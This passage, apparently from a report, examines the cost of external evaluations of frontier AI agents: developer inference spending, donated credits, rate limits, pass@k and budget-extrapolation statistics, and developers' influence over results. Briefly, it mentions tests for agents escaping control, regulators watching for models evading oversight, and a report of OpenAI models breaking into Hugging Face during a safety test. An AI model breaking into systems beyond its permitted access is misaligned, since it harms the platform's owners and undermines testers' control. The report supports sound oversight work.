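OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures. In October 2026, the company's median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at API list prices, the rates outside customers pay for direct access to the models. The researcher at the 90th percentile used about $23,000 a day.

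| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | – |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The March figure comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, the August figures from an earlier OpenAI report, and the September figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The median rose about 170-fold in seven months, partly because researchers now run many agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

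These sums cover everyday research work, such as monitoring training runs and answering technical questions, so they don't measure spending on evaluations. They also don't show how much goes to a single task. A researcher who divides $2,400 among ten tasks spends $240 on each, about the price of the gotree run, and a serious outside tester can match that.

The bigger difference is in volume. A hundred researchers at the median rate would use $240,000 of inference a day. The whole $250-a-run suite costs $150,000, less than one day of that use, and the $1.56 million suite costs as much as six and a half days of it.

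Developers have a reason to keep spending because coding agents do useful work for them. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, iXBT reports. Outside testers, by contrast, usually have no use for the code that agents write during a test.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. OpenAI's figures make this plausible. Over 21 working days, the median researcher uses about $50,000 of inference, or 2,500 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses inference worth about 24,000 times that price. But outside testers spend far more than subscribers,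 so the gap between testers and developers is much smaller.

Anthropic tracks its spending too. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff saw the company's spending on agent inference over time. They also saw how much agents had spent on internal benchmark tasks, according to the list of data that Mowshowitz quotes. The benchmark figure would be especially useful to outsiders because it shows what budget a developer considers sufficient for a test. But Anthropic redacted the detailed description of these data, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

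List prices probably overstate what inference costs a developer, since they normally include a profit margin. If half of the list price were margin, the $1.56 million suite would cost the developer $780,000. The developer saves less when its servers are full, because each test then takes capacity from paying customers or other experiments.

The list price of the same work can also vary several-fold. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 copies of the company's coding agent, Codex, for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens at a list price of $1.3 million, which OpenAI covered, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. The bill would have been about $300,000 without Codex's fast mode, which charges more for speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI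 bill reveals the real cost*. That is 50 cents per million tokens instead of $2.16, and close to the 55 cents in MirrorCode.

### Who pays for outside tests

Tests of short tasks are cheap enough for a university group. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 each.

UK AISI's study of larger token budgets cost more, but probably not by a huge factor. Its SWE-Bench Pro portion involved 6,000 runs, with six models each making five attempts at 100 tasks under two conditions. If every run had used its full 30 million tokens at MirrorCode's rate of 55 cents per million, the total would have been $99,000. Some of the models cost more per token, but most runs stopped before reaching the cap.

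METR has set much higher budgets for individual tasks. In its July 2026 study of expenditure horizons, it gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up a program that people had already heavily optimised, according to The Decoder. The estimated horizons were between $0 and $3,300, so the cap was at least three times what was worth spending on any of the agents. An outside tester can therefore afford to find the point of diminishing returns on one expensive task, but may not be able to do so on 100. One six-day METR investigation reportedly used about $400,000 in API credits, and the estimate for two months was $10 million or more.

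METR doesn't have to raise all of this money itself. Donors fund the organisation, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, but the AI companies it works with provide access and tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). METR's website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and METR uses their tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI does pay some outside assessors, with either funding or subsidised compute, and says the payment never depends on favourable results, according to Stan Ventures.

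A theft from METR shows how large these donations of credits can be. In an August 2026 security update, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key in March and used it to run public models. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (2026) reports that they used $600,000 of credits, all of which the model's developer had given METR for free. The key was on a server that a researcher had left open to the internet, and a fault had silently disabled the login check in an app written largely by AI.

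Nobody noticed the theft for weeks because the free credits had no spending limit and METR used so many tokens itself that the extra use didn't stand out. If METR had been paying, it would probably have noticed sooner from the bill. The stolen credits would have covered four runs of the suite at $250 each.

Free credits let a small nonprofit run tests that it couldn't otherwise afford, but they also give developers influence over the tests. A developer can decline to renew the credits after an unwelcome result, and testers know this even if nobody mentions it. METR refuses payment, which removes one incentive to please developers but not this one.

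Credits can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose one developer gives a tester enough credits for 10 million tokens per run and another gives enough for 1 million. In UK AISI's tests on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, an increase of that size raised scores by about 25%. The tester can make the comparison fair by limiting both models to 1 million tokens, which will underestimate both, or by paying for the second model's extra tokens itself.

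Public and philanthropic funding gives outside testers some independence from developers. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports that the European Commission has hired METR and other outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of AI models evading human oversight. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has invited proposals for work on capability evaluations, including how outsiders get access to models.

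More money wouldn't solve every problem, because skilled evaluators are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026). The assessment at Anthropic included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Extra credits would hardly have sped up that kind of work.

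### Rate limits and short access windows

Even a tester with unlimited credits can run out of time. Developers set rate limits on how many tokens a customer can use per minute, and a tester may have access to a model for only a short period before its release.

The time that a suite needs under a rate limit is at least

number of runs × tokens per run / tokens allowed per minute.

Suppose the limit is 10 million tokens a minute, covering tokens of every type, and tokens cost 55 cents per million.

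| Price per run | Tokens per run | Time for 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 9 million | 9 hours |
| $250 | 450 million | 19 days |
| $2,600 | 4.7 billion | 197 days |

With two weeks of access, the tester could finish the first suite, about three-quarters of the second and 7% of the third. A higher rate limit would help with the second suite, but if each run in the third takes 19 days, none could finish in two weeks, however many ran in parallel. The tester would probably leave out the longest tasks or stop them early, which would make the test least informative about the newest abilities.

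Rate limits can also lower a score directly if waiting counts toward a run's time limit. Counting only working time avoids this, but the run then takes up more of the access window.

Testers of unreleased models depend on developers for more than tokens. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also shared the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, which matters because the choice of scaffold can change a score by more than ten points. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

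METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Anyone can download the weights of most of these companies' models, so a tester can run them on rented processors without asking permission. The tester still has to pay for the processors, but the developer can't set a rate limit or end the access.

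### Can testers wait for prices to fall?

A test that is too expensive today may soon become affordable. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that, if the trend continues, any ability AI has today will soon be very cheap. Testers could then measure it without developers' help.

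If prices fall by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is

log(cost today / budget) / log(r).

The table applies this to the $1.56 million suite. In the middle row, costs halve every three months, the rate used earlier in the report as an illustration.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Wait until it costs $150,000 | Wait until it costs $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | $173,000 | 13 months | 20 months |
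| 16-fold | $97,500 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 900-fold | $1,700 | 4 months | 6 months |

The actual wait may be longer, because Cottier's estimates are for the price per token. If a model reaches the same score at a ninth of the price per token but needs three times as many tokens, the cost of a run falls only by a factor of three. Trends on established benchmarks also may not hold for runs that last days, which few people have measured.

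A more serious objection is that the warning needs to come before the ability is cheap to use. Prices fall for testers and misusers at the same time, but misusers need far fewer runs. Someone who wants to carry out a single attack might need only one $2,600 run, while a tester who wants a reliable success rate over 100 tasks needs 600 such runs. Many people could therefore afford to use an ability before most testers could afford to measure it properly.

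The developer has the ability even earlier, while it is still expensive. If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, or that agents will escape control inside a company, a test a year later comes too late to prevent the harm. At Faisal's figure of one doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that the best models can finish would become about 12 times as long during a 13-month wait. By then, the developer would have long since replaced the model being tested.

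Even a delay of a few months can matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, nearly four months before the review came out. According to KSL, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much its progress was accelerating. Inference prices didn't cause this delay, since the work consisted mostly of studying internal data, but the case shows how little time a tester may have.

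Waiting for prices to fall before testing is more reasonable when the main danger is widespread misuse by people with little money. They can't use an ability until it is cheap, so a test at the same low budget can still come in time. Later tests are also useful for research, such as for checking whether an early warning was correct. But later tests can't replace early ones when the main concern is a state or the developer itself, because neither has to wait for a lower price.

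### Which tests are within reach?

For short tasks on released models, money is hardly an obstacle. Vals AI reported a cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, so 600 runs would cost $774. At that rate, 600 runs for each of a dozen combinations of model and setting would cost under $10,000. A small research group can pay that without credits and choose its own budgets and publication date.

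A well-funded tester can afford to run tasks of about a working week. At the earlier estimate of $44 to $193 in tokens per 40-hour task, 600 runs would cost $26,000 to $116,000. Runs at the limit of a model's ability could cost several times more, because Ord found that costs rise steeply there.

For week-long tasks, timing people will probably cost much more than running agents. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its expenditure study, a 40-hour attempt by one professional costs $6,000. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $1.8 million, at least 15 times as much as running the agents. This expense helps explain why METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its suite. In the expenditure study, METR also notes that most benchmarks of AI research either report no human baseline or have one only at 8 or 40 hours. Testers need human timings to estimate a time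 horizon, but not if they only want to compare two models.

Many-agent runs are harder to afford. Steinberger's 100 agents cost about $100 each per day at the standard rate and $433 in fast mode. At those rates, a team of 1,000 agents working for 30 hours, like the one that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, would cost between $125,000 and $540,000, and six runs of the same task would cost $750,000 to $3.3 million. The true figures could be quite different, because Steinberger used another company's models for different work. On these estimates, an outside tester might be able to pay for a single demonstration, but not for enough runs to measure a success rate across a whole suite.

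Developers already use agents in groups. Testing one agent at a time can accurately measure how well that agent fixes bugs without showing what a thousand of them can do together. Large teams of agents also need high rate limits, so an outside tester would probably need the developer's cooperation even if a grant covered the bill.

For unreleased models, the developer's permission matters more than the price. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR describes getting access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* warns that tighter security will make such access harder to get.

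One answer is to bring testers inside the company. Anthropic has announced "employee-like" access for six METR staff, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article describes this as access to the company's premises and researchers, but that description doesn't specify how much inference the six can use. It adds that such access is at the company's discretion and gives testers far less independence than bank examiners have.

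OpenAI also agreed to embed outside assessors in late 2026. At either company, giving assessors an inference allowance like an employee's would remove much of the difference in spending. Six people spending at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher would use $14,400 a day, or about $790,000 over eleven weeks. That would pay for the whole $250-a-run suite five times, or for half of the $2,600-a-run suite. At the 90th-percentile rate, they would spend $7.6 million, enough to complete the $2,600-a-run suite nearly five times. Without such an allowance, embedded assessors might be able to inspect the company's most expensive runs but couldn't repeat them.

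## Can cheaper tests stand in for full-budget tests?

A tester who can't afford full-budget runs can stop runs early, do fewer of them or leave out tasks, and then estimate the full-budget results. Alternatively, the developer can pay for the full-budget runs.

### Extending the curve from small budgets

In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti agrees with Noam Brown that safety evaluations should project performance at larger budgets. An attacker with a valuable target has good reason to outspend the tester, for instance by trying many versions of a prompt or using other models to improve an attack. Cerruti would therefore label each safety claim with the conditions under which it holds.

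The simplest projection is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 analysis with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. If a coding benchmark behaves the same way, the score at a budget of t tokens is

score(t) = a + b·log₂(t),

where b is the number of points gained per doubling.

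Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks once each with a cap of 4 million tokens. In the logs, it had solved 20% of the tasks by 1 million tokens, 26% by 2 million and 32% by 4 million, so b is 6 points per doubling. A budget of 50 million tokens is 3.6 doublings above 4 million, so the projected score is 54%. Measuring that score directly could use up to 12.5 times as many tokens as the original test.

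Even if the linear trend holds exactly, chance makes the projected score much less certain than the measured score. The slope depends on only the 60 tasks the agent solved between 1 million and 4 million tokens. The 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 36% for the measured score and 46% to 62% for the projected score.

The line also has to flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. Brown compares a $100 test with a state's $10 million, a gap of nearly 17 doublings. Extended that far, the line in the example reaches 132%.

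Whether low-budget runs can predict high-budget performance is still an open question, according to UK AISI, which is developing methods for it. The institute's results allow a rough check on software tasks. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro by at least 13 points on average, on the more cautious reading of its figures. If each tenfold increase in tokens added 13 points, Terminal-Bench scores would rise by 1.8 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, and the measured gain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* was 1.3. SWE-Bench Pro scores would rise by 3.5 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens, but the measured gain was 0.3. The prediction was reasonably close over a short range on Terminal-Bench, where scores were still rising, but more than ten times too high on SWE-Bench Pro, where they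 had flattened.

Other long runs also suggest that straight-line extrapolations overshoot. *When Agents Slow Down* found diminishing returns, and *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse. Some lost answers they had got right with a smaller budget, so a score that counts only the final answer can fall as the budget grows, which a rising line can't represent.

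For a safety test, a projection that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high. Models have completed "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated network attack, with budgets larger than 10 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no completions and projected none at any budget. Partial credit would help, because the exercise has 32 steps and the tester could project how many a model would complete. Most coding tasks have no such steps and count only as solved or unsolved.

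Extending the line from 10 million to 100 million tokens assumes that this increase brings as many new tasks within reach as the last tenfold increase did. Human completion times can be used to check this. If a task that takes a person one hour needs 2 million tokens, and longer tasks need proportionally more, the larger budget adds tasks that take a person 5 to 50 hours. Scores will level off if the suite has few tasks of that length, however capable the model is. They may keep rising if it has many, but the small-budget runs provide little evidence about whether the model can do those tasks.

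Brown concedes that the only way to see some behaviour in very long runs may be to run them. A projected score estimates how many tasks an agent would solve, so it can't predict what else the agent would do along the way. For example, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

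### Predicting many attempts from a few

Suppose an agent fails a task five times out of five. Its true success rate p could still be well above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which five failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%.

An agent with a 45% success rate would almost certainly solve the task within ten attempts. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the upper bound on pass@k is

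1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on pass@1 | Upper bound on pass@10 | Upper bound on pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% |

The number of failures needed to rule out success within k attempts grows in proportion to k. To show that pass@10 is below 5% on a single task, a tester needs about 585 failures in a row, which would cost about $146,000 at $250 per run.

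Predicting the average pass@k of a whole benchmark is easier, because the results across tasks show how difficulty varies. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues compared ways of doing this in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The most common method plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Its predictions were poor and often exceeded 100%. One reason is that the points on the plot all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent. Another is that the curve may only become straight at values of k far larger than those measured.

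An earlier alternative grouped problems by their estimated success rates and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. Its predictions were consistently too low at large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. If α and β are the fitted parameters and B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics software, the prediction is

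pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

They also concentrate the attempts on hard problems, since an agent will almost certainly solve an easy one within k attempts and measuring its exact success rate adds little. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the problem with the fewest attempts. For predicting pass@10, their formula for the ideal allocation gives a problem with a 5% success rate about 140 times as many attempts as one with a 50% success rate.

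Kazdan and colleagues checked the predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, which covered competitive programming, mathematics and eliciting harmful answers. Their method came closest to the true pass@k across models and datasets. However, it assumes that attempts are independent and that the success rate on each problem stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to an agent that uses feedback from one attempt in the next. They also couldn't check success rates below about one in 10,000, which can matter when millions of people use a model.

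The choice of distribution matters too. Suppose a beta distribution fitted to the tasks' success rates has α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. Pass@1 is then 20%, pass@5 is 39% and pass@1000 is 78%, and about 37% of tasks have a success rate below 1%. If the agent can in fact never solve those tasks, pass@5 is only 0.3 points lower, a difference that a test with five runs per task would be very unlikely to detect, but pass@1000 drops from 78% to 63%.

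Comparing two similar models also takes many runs. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes Bayesian intervals for small numbers of trials and tests them on biased coins that stand in for models. Even 80 trials weren't enough to confidently separate two coins with similar success rates.

### Running fewer tasks

Benchmarks that ask for a single answer can often be made much smaller. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites 100- to 200-fold reductions that kept nearly the same ranking. That figure comes from Perlitz and colleagues' 2023 study of HELM, a Stanford test suite with 42 scenarios. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, cut the general-knowledge test MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

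For agents, Hugging Face gives a much smaller reduction of 2 to 3.5 times. The original study, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a reduction of 1.8 to 3.3 times. Agent benchmarks have less to remove because they usually contain dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands. Each remaining task still requires a long run.

Ndzomga's method tests new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, can't help rank them. In a standard statistical model of test questions, the information a task provides about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving it, and is highest when p is 50%.

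On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this filter kept 39 of the 89 tasks, and the resulting ranking had a 0.98 correlation with the ranking from all 89, where 1 means an identical order. But random sets of the same size did just as well on average. The filter was more useful on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, where it kept 21 tasks and had an average correlation of 0.92. Random sets averaged 0.90, but an unlucky one scored only 0.70. The smaller test saved a median of $94.50 per agent.

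The smaller task sets preserved rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga chose tasks using some scaffolds and tested agents on another, the best methods had an average rank correlation of 0.92, but their predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores. A tester could therefore say with some confidence that one agent is better than another, but not that it solves 60% of the full benchmark. Ndzomga advises against using the method for absolute claims about capability, which most safety thresholds require.

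The filter also removes the hardest tasks. That makes sense for ranking, because a test of only the hardest tasks ranked agents badly when nearly all the agents failed. But a tester looking for a new ability would first check the tasks that no earlier agent has solved. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark after a large jump in capability, which is also when a full test of a new model is most expensive.

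Removing tasks doesn't necessarily save much money either. In the earlier example of a $102,900 suite, dropping 40 of the 80 cheapest tasks saves only $1,200, about 1%, because the five longest tasks account for most of the cost.

A tester can sometimes make better use of the same number of runs. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to find how much of the variation in results came from models, tasks and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of at least 0.93. The reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because a model that does well with one scaffold may do worse with another. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10.

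With n tasks and a scaffolds, their formula is

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/a + E/(n·a)),

where M is the variance between models, T and S measure how much a model's relative performance depends on the task and the scaffold, and E is the remaining noise. Suppose M and S are both 1, T is 2 and E is 3.3. A test with 50 tasks and two scaffolds has a reliability of 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while 25 tasks with four scaffolds would raise it to 0.73 with no extra runs.

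Hardy and colleagues also estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Planning the test this way could cut costs by up to 83%. However, this applies to ranking models on agent work in general. The nine benchmarks include web browsing and customer service, which can't replace coding tasks in a test of coding ability.

### Spending more only where it helps

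A high cap on every run wastes money on runs that have already gone wrong. In the March 2026 analysis, AISI and Irregular looked for a sensible cap by plotting the cost per success at different budgets. A very low cap produces few successes, so each one is expensive. Raising the cap lowers the cost per success at first, but eventually most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway, and the cost rises again. The table shows an invented example.

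| Cap per run | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | $1.00 | $50 |
| $5 | 25% | $4.50 | $18 |
| $20 | 40% | $14.25 | $36 |

AISI suggests that the lowest point on this curve, $5 in the example, lets a tester estimate capability without overspending. But raising the cap from $5 to $20 adds 15 percentage points to the success rate, with each additional success costing $65. A company that wants cheap bug fixes might stop at $5, while an attacker who expects to gain $1,000 from a success would continue. Stopping at the lowest point is therefore a poor way to find out what a model can do.

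UK AISI's more recent idea of a "minimum informative budget" fits that aim better. The tester raises the budget until the model's reach stops increasing. The institute is still working out how to define this budget. The main risk is stopping at a temporary plateau. Comparing the budget with how long humans take on the longest tasks would reveal some of these cases.

Testers could save more by stopping individual runs that are going to fail, but these are hard to recognise. In the Ramp study, the best model judged only two-thirds of interrupted runs correctly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts of AI training runs and of research agents' progress. On smooth training curves, the best language model's error was about a third of that from assuming no change after the first 20% of the run. For a single run by a research agent, forecasts were no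 better than assuming its score would stay the same.

Forecasts based on several agent runs at the same task were more useful. They ranked tasks by how much they would still improve, with a correlation of 0.72. A tester with little money left might therefore do better to choose which tasks to run longer than to judge each run separately.

A run's token use is easier to predict than its success. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method that forecasts how many more tokens an agent will use. In replays of recorded runs, budgets based on these forecasts let as many runs finish as a fixed budget did, with 21.3% fewer tokens. But a run can finish without solving its task, so the result doesn't show which interrupted runs would have succeeded.

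Extending only promising runs can also bias the score. Suppose 100 runs hit the cap and a tester extends the 30 that look most promising, of which 15 succeed. If 7 of the other 70 would also have succeeded if extended, the true success rate is 22%. The tester would get 15% by counting all 70 as failures, or 50% by leaving them out.

The tester can correct this by also extending a random sample of the runs that look hopeless. If the sample is 14 of the 70, each success in it counts as five. On average, this method gives the correct 22%, with a standard error of about 5 points, while extending 44 runs instead of 100. A comparison between models also needs the same rule for both, since a judge may be better at spotting one model's promising runs than another's.

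Repeating a task until the agent succeeds causes a different bias. The agent's observed success rate is 100% if it succeeds on the first run and 50% if it first succeeds on the second. For an agent with a true rate of 30%, these observed rates average 52%. The beta-distribution method avoids this problem. Kazdan and colleagues show that the fit remains valid when the choice of the next task depends only on earlier results.

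### Relying on the developer

Some testers told Axios that they are getting far less time to study models before release, while the cost of computing power is rising. Developers have the computing power, so they could support full-budget tests in several ways, each requiring a different kind of trust.

| Arrangement | What the tester pays for | What the tester has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the tester's tasks | Writing the tasks and scoring the results | The developer uses the agreed model and settings, reports every run and doesn't train on the tasks |
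| The developer grants credits | Staff and computers for the agent's work | The API provides the right model, and an unwelcome result won't end the credits |
| The developer publishes score curves and run records | Checking a sample | The records are complete, and the developer made a serious effort to get good results |

When a developer runs the evaluation, the tester can keep the hidden tests and ask for only the finished code, so the developer can't adjust the agent to pass them. The developer still sees the tasks, so the tester may need new ones for the next model. Agreeing on the scaffold, the budget and the number of runs in advance makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

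Credits require less trust in the results, because the tester launches the runs and sees everything the agent does.

Published curves are the cheapest to check, but a small check can detect only large errors. Suppose a developer reports a 30% success rate from 600 runs at $250 each. Repeating 30 of the runs costs $7,500, compared with $150,000 for all 600. With 30 runs, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the check would probably reveal a true rate of 55% but could easily miss one of 40%.

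Reading the records costs less than repeating the runs. If 5% of the records are false, a checker who can recognise a false record has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 59. However, sampling can't reveal runs that the developer left out or show how the model would have done with a better scaffold.

Cheaper tests have a serious weakness when they are used to assess safety, because a developer may prefer a low score and can get one, without saying anything false, by using a small budget or a poor scaffold. A tester with money for only a few runs should therefore run them at the highest budget, with a scaffold of its own choice.

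Sharing detailed results would also stop different groups from paying for the same tests. According to Hugging Face, developers, academics and auditors often run overlapping evaluations because earlier testers published only a final score. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. The EvalEval Coalition has created Every Eval Ever, a common format for such results.

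Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish a single file with one row for each agent and task, including the outcome, model, scaffold and date. If each row also recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, anyone could reconstruct the score at every budget up to the cap. But for an unreleased model, the developer may be the only one with runs to share.
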